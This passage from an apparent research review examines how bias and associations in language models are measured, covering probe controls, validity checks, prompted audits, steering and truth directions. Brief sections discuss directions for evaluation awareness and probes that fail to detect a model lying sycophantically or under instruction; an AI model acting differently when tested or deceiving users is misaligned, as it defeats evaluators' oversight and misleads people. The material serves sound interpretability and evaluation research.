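*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is an unnatural task that rewards pure memorisation, because a word like "love" always has the same tag in it but can be a noun or a verb in real text. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on a control task. By selectivity it would have been the worst probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe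 alone. Activations that clearly identify each word will help any probe memorise the labels.

A more basic limit for association scores is that random labels remove every real pattern at once. If a probe meant to detect wealth actually detected rarity, it would still do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would look selective.

### Surface wording and scrambled labels

The main risk with a difference-of-means direction is that it picks up the wrong feature. Memorising is less of a worry, because the direction has no weights fitted to the texts it is scored on. Noël, whose study showed how much directions for evaluation awareness depend on framing, adapted the control task to test whether a direction has picked up the wrong feature.

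The first check used no language model. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order, to distinguish tests from ordinary requests among the 400 scoring texts. Noël scored the classifier by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure also used for the directions. AUROC is the probability of ranking a test above an ordinary request, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The classifier reached 0.993 on texts held out from its training. With shuffled labels it reached 0.515, and text length alone gave 0.595.

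The task was so easy because the tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary texts were real requests from users. The classifier relied on "choice" and "choices" to identify tests, and on "write" and "message" to identify ordinary requests. A direction that tracked the multiple-choice format could therefore score well even if it had no connection to being tested. Noël does not claim that the classifier beats the directions, because the classifier had learned from labelled texts of this kind and the directions had not.

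The second check measured how well a meaningless direction would score. Manek, whose published results Noël re-examined, had built directions from 204 questions. Each question came in two versions with the answer letter swapped, one standing for a test and the other for ordinary use. The direction was the average difference between their activations. Noël kept the questions, the models and the scoring, but multiplied each question's difference by +1 or −1 at random:

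scrambled direction = average of ±(activations on one version − activations on the other)

In a layer chosen beforehand, scrambled directions would have an average AUROC of 0.5. The published score is the largest distance from 0.5, above or below, in any layer, so chance deviations raise it. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the published score was 0.211, while scrambled directions averaged 0.148 with one prompt format and 0.206 with another. Manek's released files do not record which format produced the published figure. For the largest of the four models, the published score was 0.190, and scrambled directions averaged 0.220 and 0.203 with the two formats. Across all eight combinations of model and format, the average for scrambled directions was between 70% and 116% of the published score.

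These results weaken the case for judging a score by its distance from zero. A direction with no consistent meaning can score about 0.2, which would otherwise look like moderate success. When Noël required a published score to exceed the scrambled average by two standard deviations, one model passed with only the first format and two others with only the second.

The results do not rule out an internal representation of being tested. Noël limits the claim to this way of measuring it, and a better direction, scored on texts with matching formats, might still detect one. The 70% figure is also not the share of a published score that comes from surface wording, because choosing the best layer raises the scrambled scores too. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.60 between score and model size across 15 models. That finding held up fairly well under a weaker check, falling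 to 0.56 after Noël subtracted the expected gain from choosing the best layer.

Noël found the same problem with directions for refusal, where the texts are harmful and harmless requests. Bag-of-words again reached 0.993, and across both concepts only three of the 11 combinations of model and concept passed the two-standard-deviation test. Nobody has shown that directions for wealth or gender have the same problem, but both checks take little compute to run on them.

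A stricter control shuffles labels only among texts that share the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The study shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in its main analysis still did better on the real labels. A researcher studying surnames could likewise shuffle the wealth labels among equally rare names. This control would have been difficult to apply to Noël's scoring texts, because texts with the same format almost always have the same label.

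### Measures that should agree

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more general check in 1959. Different measures of the same concept should correlate strongly (*convergent validity*), and measures of different concepts should correlate less strongly, even when they use the same method (*discriminant validity*).

Suppose a researcher measures gender and class associations in many models, using both next-word probabilities and written answers. If the two gender scores correlate at 0.6, and the gender and class scores from written answers correlate at 0.2, the gender scores pass both tests. If those two correlations are swapped, the written-answer scores mostly reflect how each model handles that kind of question. The first IAT experiment had this problem with its tests on flowers and musical instruments.

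Early measures of bias in language models did poorly on checks of whether they measured the associations they named. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) points out that researchers first used WEAT, the word-vector test, to show that human associations appear in text, and only later treated it as a predictor of bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) that choosing suitable attribute words can make almost any word look gendered relative to another.

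*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle and colleagues, 2021) compared many such measures and found that those based on embeddings correlate poorly with one another, according to the summary in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). These results concern older models, but newer work has not found better agreement. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compared scores based on token probabilities with scores from a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two kinds of score correlated very weakly, and so did different versions of the sentence task.

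### Recent comparisons across models

The newest comparison tests prompted measures of bias in written output, so it provides no direct evidence about internal associations. Guey and colleagues ran ten bias audits on the same ten recent models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The tasks ranged from writing descriptions of people to choosing between two equally qualified job candidates. Eight audits detected gender bias, and in the other two nearly all the models gave neutral answers.

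The eight audits did not agree on which models were most biased. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match, was 0.07, while random rankings of this kind average 0.12. Noise could explain this, because no audit had a reliability above 0.57. Guey and colleagues therefore added six older or smaller models, which differed more from one another and from the rest. The reliability of the description-writing audit rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but agreement between audits stayed at chance level. The researchers conclude that the audits probably measure different things.

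The comparison is inconclusive even with the added models. Two of the other audits still had reliabilities of only 0.22 and 0.13, and the comparison did not include the two most reliable audits. By Spearman's attenuation formula, measures with reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.22 would correlate at only about 0.40 even if they measured the same thing.

The direction of the bias is better evidence for their conclusion, because it reversed between tasks too consistently to be noise. On a scale where positive scores favour men or match the stereotype, descriptions of people averaged +0.57 and the choice between job candidates averaged −0.37, which favours women. Both averages kept their sign in every resampling of the test items. On social class, models forced to choose picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions, although their descriptions of people leaned slightly towards the stereotype.

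Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined discriminant validity using 53 models and 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For bias, the design of the benchmark mattered more than the group it covered. Model rankings on race and gender questions from the same benchmark were more alike than rankings on gender questions from two different benchmarks.

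One study found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the text gives no way to know. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

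Desai and colleagues caution that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which can raise correlations between unrelated benchmarks. A weak correlation can also mean that "bias" covers several distinct things and that each benchmark measures one of them well. That defence is reasonable, but a researcher who relies on it can no longer claim that one score measures a model's gender bias in general.

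### Agreement with people's response times

Researchers often validate an association score by comparing it with human data. The largest comparison with IAT data is *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* (Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, 2026). It compares 25 language models, in 675 variants, with the response times of 802,070 people in the UK and US who took the gender–career IAT between 2005 and 2021.

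For most of the models, the score was the distance between the vectors of two words, such as "Ben" and "career". This is an internal measure, and even for the large language models it used only the fixed vectors and no activations. Porshnev and colleagues expected people to respond faster when the distance was smaller. They tested whether the distances improved predictions of average response times that already took account of country, word frequency and word length. About 48% of the variants did. The correlations with response time, ignoring their sign, were:

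| Type of model | Average correlation | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of short word sequences | 0.177 | 0.491 |
| Vectors built from word counts | 0.216 | 0.535 |
| Word2vec (a small network trained to predict nearby words) | 0.208 | 0.597 |
| Large language models (Llama and Mistral) | 0.459 | 0.659 |

The large language models' correlations consistently ran in the wrong direction, with people responding faster when the distance was larger, even though these models look best in the table. Correlations for GloVe, the embedding used in the original WEAT study, also ran in the wrong direction. GloVe was not trained on human feedback, so such training can't be the main explanation.

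The choice of words may be part of the problem. The IAT mixes personal names with common nouns. People respond faster to names, and distances in the large models depend heavily on whether a word is a name, so a strong correlation could reflect the difference between names and nouns and have little to do with gender or careers. This does not explain the reversed sign, though, because Porshnev and colleagues report that names had smaller distances as well as faster responses, which should have produced the expected positive correlation.

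The unexplained reversal was also highly repeatable. When the researchers split the participants into two random halves, the models' results for the two halves correlated above 0.99. More participants would make the result more precise, but would not show what the distances measure. The study covered only one IAT topic, so the reversal may not occur with race or age.

### What a match with people shows

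A correlation in the expected direction would mainly show that a model had learned a cultural pattern from text, which supports reading the score as a measure of association. RPAM's agreement with human ratings of pleasantness supports the same reading. Neither result shows whether or how the association affects the model's behaviour.

A word2vec model trained on 200 million words of television subtitles gave the best match to people's response times, as measured by a statistic that rewards fit and penalises extra complexity. That model is a table of word vectors and can't make decisions, such as whether to recommend a candidate, so a match with people cannot by itself be evidence about decisions.

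A model that makes decisions can use the same association in different ways. It needs to link nursing with women to describe the workforce accurately or to notice that a job advertisement relies on a stereotype. It could also use the link to rank a male applicant for a nursing job below an equally qualified woman. The same association score is compatible with all these uses, so telling them apart requires measuring the model's decisions or intervening on its activations.

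People's IAT scores are also a weak standard for this purpose, because they predict little about how an individual acts. They correlate with behaviour at only about 0.10 to 0.27. In the audits by Guey and colleagues, Qwen3-235B leaned towards the stereotype by 0.56 when describing people and towards women by 0.83 when choosing whom to hire.

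## Association scores as predictors of biased text and decisions

Published correlations between association scores and the behaviour they are meant to predict range from about zero to 0.99. Their size depends heavily on whether researchers compare items, prompts or models, and on how closely the behaviour resembles the association test.

### Early studies of fine-tuned models

The first prediction studies mostly used word embeddings and masked language models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words. Developers usually fine-tuned these models, training them further on a single task such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Researchers compared an internal measure of the original model with the fine-tuned model's bias on the task. Steed and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that bias inside the original model carries over into the fine-tuned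 model's behaviour.

The results were mostly negative. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared intrinsic bias with application bias across hundreds of trained models. By Abdullah X's account, they found no reliable correlation across settings. Having too few models can't explain that result, though it might explain similar results in later studies that used only eight or ten. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Steed and colleagues and Cao and colleagues (2022) also found little transfer between the two kinds of bias.

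One possible reason is that the internal and task measures had little in common. Cao and colleagues' internal measure compared the probabilities a model assigned to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a sentence. Their task measure came from a different dataset and used a separate classifier to identify stereotypes in the model's text. A low correlation between two such measures could mean that the bias did not transfer, or only that they measured different things.

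Other studies did find a link. Jin and colleagues (2021) reported that internal bias carried over to later tasks, and that reducing it could make the fine-tuned model fairer. Orgad and colleagues (2022) instead reduced bias on the task and checked what changed inside the model. A probe-based measure tracked the task bias better than WEAT did, so some of the early failures to find a link may have been due to WEAT.

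In all these studies, fine-tuning changed the model's weights between the two measurements. Most people now adapt a model by writing a prompt, which doesn't change the weights, so an association score is more likely to predict behaviour.

### The same sentences in two answer formats

Sivakumar and colleagues kept the weights fixed and used one formula for both measurements. They tested four models on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and contain a pronoun. Half the sentences are ambiguous, like "The mechanic called the nurse because he was late." In the other half the grammar allows only one reading, as in "The mechanic called the nurse and asked her for advice", where "her" has to be the nurse. The formula gives each occupation a score:

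selection bias = rate of choosing the occupation when the pronoun is male − rate when it is female

If a model picks the nurse in 20% of sentences with a male pronoun and 75% of those with a female one, the nurse's score is −55 percentage points. For the internal measure, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations. To measure the behaviour this was meant to predict, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about the same sentence, with either no solved examples in the prompt or a few.

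Across occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers varied the number of solved examples from 20 to 100, or chose examples that went against the stereotype. They ran a similar comparison on questions from the bias benchmark BBQ, where the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

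The WinoBias correlations use 200 points per model, from 40 occupations and five random seeds. The internal scores did not vary with the seed, so only 40 of the points are independent. This makes little practical difference, because with 40 points a correlation of 0.94 still has a 95% interval of about 0.89 to 0.97.

The bigger limitation is that the behaviour being predicted is almost the same as the measurement, since both use the same sentences and pairs of occupations and only the answer format changes. The correlation is therefore closer to a reliability check than to a test of predictive validity. It is good evidence that prompting does not remove a model's biases, but much weaker evidence that the score for "nurse" would predict how the model treats a man who applies for a nursing job.

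A high correlation across occupations can also hide a large change in the amount of bias. The table gives the average size of the selection bias, in percentage points and ignoring its direction:

| Model | Ambiguous, internal | Ambiguous, prompted with examples | Unambiguous, internal | Unambiguous, prompted with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0 | 45.9 | 27.7 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.4 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
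| Falcon 40B | 39.7 | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.7 | 45.5 | 22.4 | 12.8 |

(The published figures for prompts without examples are identical for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in all eight columns, which looks like a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

In Llama 3 70B, prompting with examples halved the bias on ambiguous sentences, but the ranking of occupations by bias stayed nearly the same. A user could rely on the internal score to identify which occupations to worry about, but it would overstate how biased the answers are.

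The same results don't help much in choosing between models. Internal and prompted bias, averaged over both kinds of sentence, correlate at about 0.85 across the four models, but the correlation depends entirely on Llama 3 70B. Among the other three, Llama 3 8B had the most internal bias and the least bias when prompted with examples.

Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and a shared cultural pattern could produce much of the correlation. Llama 3 8B's biases largely followed the stereotypes in WinoBias, which come from US employment statistics. Those statistics, or another model's internal scores, might therefore predict its answers nearly as well as its own scores do. This would be easy to check, and it matters to anyone using a score to learn about a particular model.

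### What an internal score adds to human ratings

Three correlations from Hodel and colleagues allow a rough version of this check for RPAM, the measure based on next-word probabilities. RPAM correlates at 0.73 with Mistral-7B-Instruct's written pleasantness ratings and at about 0.70 with people's ratings, and the model's ratings correlate with people's at 0.89.

The three correlations imply that RPAM and the written ratings still correlate at about 0.3 after controlling for the human ratings. With 398 words, this is very unlikely to be chance. RPAM therefore contains some information about this model's ratings that human ratings don't, but much less than one would infer from the correlation of 0.73.

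Hodel and colleagues also used RPAM to predict how two models classified film reviews. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score 0.5. For Mistral-7B, RPAM scored 0.74 over 804 sentences, compared with 0.93 for human labels. For a version of GPT-2, RPAM and the human labels both scored 0.92, but that version had already been trained on this collection of reviews, so its next-word probabilities probably reflected the classification task.

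In these tests, RPAM predicted written output, and it did better than earlier internal measures where a comparison was possible. But none of the three criteria involves a social group, and Hodel and colleagues did not test whether RPAM's scores for race and gender predict how a model treats people.

### A word test and a decision in one prompt

Bai and colleagues tested whether word scores predicted decisions about people. The odds ratio of 2.7 from their combined prompts comes from a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the word score as the only predictor. The coefficient was 0.986 (95% interval 0.753 to 1.219), so the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.1 to 3.4.

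That ratio is for a one-point rise in the score, half the length of the scale. If GPT-4 made biased decisions 50% of the time at a score of 0, the regression would predict 73% at a score of 1 and 55% at a score of 0.2. A prompt that produces slightly more stereotyped pairings would therefore be only slightly more likely to produce a biased decision.

Scores from OpenAI's embedding models also predicted GPT-4's decisions, but less well than the prompted score did. Bai and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama3-Chat-8B to compare the two kinds of score within one model. The prompted score again predicted decisions better, and it agreed with the internal score only after averaging over prompts.

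The prompted score also predicts the decisions better because it resembles them. Bai and colleagues deliberately matched the content of the two, because they thought that mismatched measures had obscured the relation in earlier work. They acknowledge that this may make the decisions less realistic. They also conclude that tests will predict decisions better when they resemble those decisions more closely, similar to the correspondence principle in people.

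### The same tests in separate conversations

Bai and colleagues also gave all eight models the two tasks separately, so that the word pairings could not influence the decisions, and they list the average scores in their supplement. They do not report the correlation between these averages, but readers can calculate it from the listed scores.

Across the 21 stereotypes, the correlation between average association and average decision bias is −0.10, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.35. It is also −0.10 for GPT-4 alone. With a second set of decision prompts, the correlation across all eight models' averages is −0.27. Noise does not explain the lack of a positive correlation well, because the stereotypes' association scores correlate at 0.98 between two wordings, and their decision scores correlate at 0.78 between the two sets of decision prompts.

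The stereotypes that most clearly break the pattern are the four about ethnic names:

| Stereotype | Average association score | Biased decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.78 | 54% |
| Words "black" and "white" | 0.71 | 64% |
| Disability | 0.63 | 65% |
| Women and careers | 0.36 | 74% |
| Black names | −0.03 | 72% |
| Hispanic names | −0.02 | 74% |
| Asian names | −0.03 | 78% |
| Arab or Muslim names | −0.11 | 75% |

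An unbiased model would make 50% of its decisions in the biased direction. On all four name tests, association scores were near zero, but more than 70% of decisions were in the biased direction. In the clearest example, GPT-4's association score was almost exactly 0 for Black names and almost exactly 1 for the words "black" and "white", yet it made 84% of its decisions in the biased direction on both tests.

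Much of this is probably because the name tests and the matching decisions cover different things. The name tests measure whether a model pairs a name with pleasant or unpleasant words, such as "wonderful" or "awful", while the matching decisions are about who should apply for a high-status job and who for a low-status one. A model may treat a name as no less pleasant than others and still link it with clerical work. The correlation across the 17 stereotypes other than the four name tests is about 0.32, but its interval still includes zero, and the four tests were singled out after the results were known.

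The correlation across the eight models is also 0.32, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.84. With the second set of decision prompts, it is −0.41. Here the decision scores are less stable than the association scores: they correlate at only 0.56 between the two sets of decisions, while the models' average association scores correlate at 0.93 between two wordings. A developer could rank these models fairly consistently by word association and still learn almost nothing about which one makes the most biased decisions.

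Refusals make the comparison harder to interpret. Claude 3 Opus scored between 0.65 and 1 on four of the race tests, but the supplement shows no usable decisions from it on any of them. An average that excludes these tests therefore excludes cases where a strong association led to no biased decision. Llama2Chat-7B had the weakest associations of the eight models and the second most biased decisions, but it answered few of the decisions about race other than those on ethnic names. Its average therefore gives extra weight to the hiring decisions, on which nearly every model was biased.

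These results are compatible with the odds ratio of 2.7, which compares individual GPT-4 prompts. Within one stereotype, the prompts that produce more biased pairings could still produce more biased decisions. But the separate runs are evidence against using a stereotype's average word score to judge which decisions need checking, or a model's average score to judge which model is safest.

### Surnames and matched decisions

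The clearest negative result comes from Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, which also uses a prompted measure. In an earlier exploratory phase, GPT-5.4 Mini gave elite surnames about 17 more points than common ones for having attended a prestigious institution. But over 2,000 prompts about academic selection, the scores it gave candidates with elite and common surnames differed by only 0.002 on average. Abdullah X then fixed the prompts, models and analysis plan before testing eight models on 1,032 prompts each.

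In the main decision task, each model scored the invented profiles on four kinds of legitimate evidence. Each profile appeared in three versions, with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name. A model's decision gap is the difference between its scores for the elite and common versions. The decision task is much less like the association test than it was in Bai and colleagues' study, because the model never has to connect a surname with status and can do the task well by ignoring names.

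An ordinary significance test can't show that a decision gap is small, because a noisy measurement of a large gap may also fail to reach significance. Abdullah X therefore used equivalence tests. A model passes only if one test rules out an elite advantage larger than the preset margin of 0.10 standard deviations and a second test rules out a disadvantage larger than that margin.

Three models did not pass. The estimates for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano were too imprecise to show whether their decision gaps are small. Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames by 0.095 standard deviations (p = 0.04). If none of the eight models had a real gap, at least one would have a p-value that low by chance about 28% of the time, and Abdullah X treats the finding only as a result to retest.

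Names did affect one model in a way that the elite–common gap does not measure. Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles with a surname lower than the same profiles without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common surnames and 5.8 for rare ones. These differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They suggest that the model gives lower scores when any surname is present, which a status association would not predict.

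### What eight models can show

Across the eight models, the association gap and decision gap correlated at 0.201. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation r from n models is to convert it to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.201/0.799) = 0.204

standard error = 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√5 = 0.447

95% range for z = 0.204 ± 1.96 × 0.447 = −0.673 to 1.080

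Converting the ends back gives a range of −0.59 to 0.79 for the correlation, so the data are compatible with a strong positive relation across models, a fairly strong negative one, or none. A study would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for one of 0.3. These sample sizes already account for noise, because the correlations are between the scores as measured.

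Even the sign of the correlation depends on the units. The published value of 0.201 uses decision gaps in raw score points, but some models' scores varied much more than others'. The reported effects imply that GPT-5.4 Mini's scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points, compared with about 1.2 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores changes the correlation to −0.19. This shrinks the two GPT models' gaps relative to the others and gives Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations, the largest gap.

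The second correlation, 0.065, covers 80 combinations of surname pair and model. These are not independent, because each model contributes ten. Treating them as independent gives a confidence interval of about −0.16 to 0.28, which would rule out a strong relation between the scores as measured, but the true interval is probably wider.

The reliability of the decision gaps is also unknown. Abdullah X planned repeat runs, a version with an English-language context and a comparison of providers for DeepSeek, but only if total spending stayed below $6.75. Spending had reached $7.10, so none were run. Unstable decision gaps would be enough to bring the correlation close to zero.

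The equivalence tests are less vulnerable to this problem. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash had the two largest association gaps, but their decision gaps were within about 0.002 standard deviations of zero. The repeat runs might have changed the order of the models, but only very different results would have shown large decision gaps for these two models on this task.

### Similar tasks and missing evidence

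Small samples explain why the correlations between models disagree, but not why Bai and colleagues found widespread biased decisions and Abdullah X found almost none. Both studies used prompted association scores and found that strong associations were common. Their decision tasks differed in at least two ways that could explain the different results.

Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed less bias when it answered yes-or-no questions about one person than when it compared two people and gave each a role, but some bias remained. In its yes-or-no answers, GPT-4 approved favourable assignments at similar rates for members of marginalised groups (97%) and for others (93%), but it approved unfavourable assignments more often for members of marginalised groups (85%) than for others (59%).

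The studies also differ in how much evidence the model had. In Bai and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4 usually wrote two short profiles itself and then had to assign the roles, often with little besides the names to go on. Abdullah X's profiles contained enough evidence to calculate a correct score. This difference can matter a lot, since most models in the WinoBias results showed several times more bias on ambiguous sentences than on unambiguous ones. A model that relies on an association only when it has no better evidence would show strong bias in Bai and colleagues' tasks and almost none in Abdullah X's.

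Abdullah X tested part of this explanation by removing the explicit weights for each kind of evidence, so that the models had to form an overall judgement. No difference between elite and common surnames remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the profiles still included the evidence, so the study can't show what happens when a profile contains little besides a surname.

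Clear evidence about candidates does not always prevent bias. Nghiem and colleagues (2024), cited by Abdullah X, found that hiring and salary recommendations varied with candidates' names even when their qualifications were identical. Models also do not always follow their associations when such evidence is lacking. In the audits by Guey and colleagues, models forced to choose between equally qualified candidates nearly always picked the working-class one. An association score might have detected the link with class in those models and still predicted their decisions incorrectly.

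The best way to separate these explanations would be to measure the association for one set of names in a separate conversation, then use those names in decisions with one candidate or two, and with full or almost empty profiles. If the score predicted only choices between two nearly empty profiles, it would still be useful for finding risky uses of a model, but it would be a poor guide to how the model scores a complete application.

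## Internal directions as predictors and causes of behaviour on new tasks

To test whether an association contributes to a model's decision, researchers with access to the model's activations can change them and see whether the decision changes. Psychologists have used exercises to shift people's scores on indirect measures, but they have never been able to change an association without affecting anything else in the person.

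Most of these experiments score associations using internal measures, usually positions along a direction in the model's activations. A direction found on one task is useful for inferring behaviour from associations only if it can predict or control what the model does on another task.

### Projecting, removing and adding

The invented wealth direction from the earlier example shows how the three basic operations work. Scaled to length 1, that direction is u = (1, 0). The sentence with an elite surname had activations of (2.5, 4), and the sentence with a common surname had (1.5, 4).

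*Projection* (activations · u) is the calculation that gave these sentences their scores of 2.5 and 1.5. It changes nothing in the model.

*Removal* subtracts the projection:

new activations = activations − projection × u

Both sentences now have activations of (0, 4), so the later layers can no longer use this direction to tell the surnames apart. However, zero may be an unusual value. The prompts about wealthy people and about other people had average projections of 3 and 1, so zero lies below both. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that setting demographic directions to zero left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They instead moved every projection to the midpoint between the two groups:

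new activations = activations − (projection − midpoint) × u

With a midpoint of 2, both sentences end up at (2, 4), which is a more normal place for activations to be.

*Addition*, also known as steering, pushes the activations along the direction by a chosen amount c:

new activations = activations + c × u

Adding 1 to the first activation for the common-surname sentence gives (2.5, 4), the same activations as the elite-surname sentence. Adding 20 gives (21.5, 4), which no surname would produce by itself.

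### Information that a model may not use

A probe can read a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information by removing it and measuring how much worse the model became at identifying words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

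In the first version of the test BERT could see the words, so it normally identified about 94% of them:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Words identified after removal | Words identified after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
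| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing the boundary information did not hurt performance on the task. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance for the task (0.085), although six properties are too few for a precise estimate.

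For the phrase-boundary result, the researchers edited BERT's final representation of each word, and they suggest that the model may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When they hid the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task as well as the layer.

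The random control is essential when a method removes many directions. To erase grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which lowered accuracy from 94% to 7%. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12%, so nearly all of the damage would have occurred whatever the directions represented.

Conversely, some vectors steer a model towards a simple task, such as forming plurals, even though a standard method of converting activations into words does not reveal that task (*Steerable but Not Decodable*, 2026). A direction for wealth might likewise affect how a model scores applicants without being easy to read, or it might separate surnames perfectly without affecting the scores.

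### Forecasts on new items

*Persona vectors* are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which extends the method to 53 traits. A researcher finds one by having a model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to be malicious or to be kind, and taking the difference between the mean activations. If projections onto this direction predict how malicious later answers are, researchers could use them to anticipate a problem before the model writes anything.

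*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a version of the procedure that uses five pairs of instructions for each trait, 20 questions to build the direction and 20 different questions to test it. A language model then rates how strongly each answer expresses the trait. Success on the test questions is evidence that the direction will work on other questions of the same form about the same trait, but it could still fail on a different kind of task.

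*Neural Transparency* (2025) checked persona vectors against instructions written by another language model, Claude Haiku, which produced five sets for each of five levels of a trait. Projections rose roughly in line with the requested level. This shows that projections track the instructions, but it is weaker evidence that they predict behaviour, because a model may refuse or ignore an instruction. Anyone could also tell from the prompt alone that a request for cruelty might produce cruel answers.

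Personality directions can also carry over to different kinds of text. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built directions for 385 traits from answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote while playing fictional characters. It then projected lines spoken by 256 other characters onto these directions. For a typical character, the projections correlated at 0.33 with the character's personality profile across the 385 traits, and the correlation was positive for 95% of characters. The lines contain almost no trait words, so the correlation does not come just from matching vocabulary. But the projections described the characters in the text and were not predictions of Qwen's own behaviour.

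The best evidence on predicting a model's own behaviour concerns its preferences between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B a choice of two tasks and recorded which one each model carried out. The researchers used these choices to give each of 6,000 tasks a preference score, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations at the end of the task's description.

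On tasks that the probe had not seen, the predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers held out whole topics, such as mathematics or fiction, the correlations fell slightly, to 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model did worse, so the content of the tasks does not explain the whole result. The probe predicted well, but the only behaviour tested was a choice between two tasks.

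Gilg and colleagues also tested the probe when the model's preferences changed. They prompted Gemma to play an evil character, whose preferences correlated at −0.15 with those of the ordinary assistant. The predictions of the probe trained on the assistant correlated at 0.24 with the evil character's preferences. The probe evidently measures something that changes with the character, because a fixed record of the assistant's preferences would have produced a negative correlation. But a correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variance, so the probe predicted the evil character's preferences much less accurately than the assistant's.

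### Forecasts on new kinds of case

Work on *truth directions*, which separate true statements from false ones, shows that a direction can pass many tests and still fail on an important case. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the other four.

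The same probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on the second kind had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

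A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the activations contained a direction that worked across the cases. Training on ordinary statements alone did not find it. This is a problem for anyone who builds a direction for gender or wealth from one convenient set of prompts, because they could get good results on similar prompts without learning that a more general direction exists.

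The choice of layer can cause the same kind of failure. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. Probes from the fourth layer on were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form, but those from layers 4 to 10 got almost every negated statement wrong. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on the original task could not have known which layer to use.

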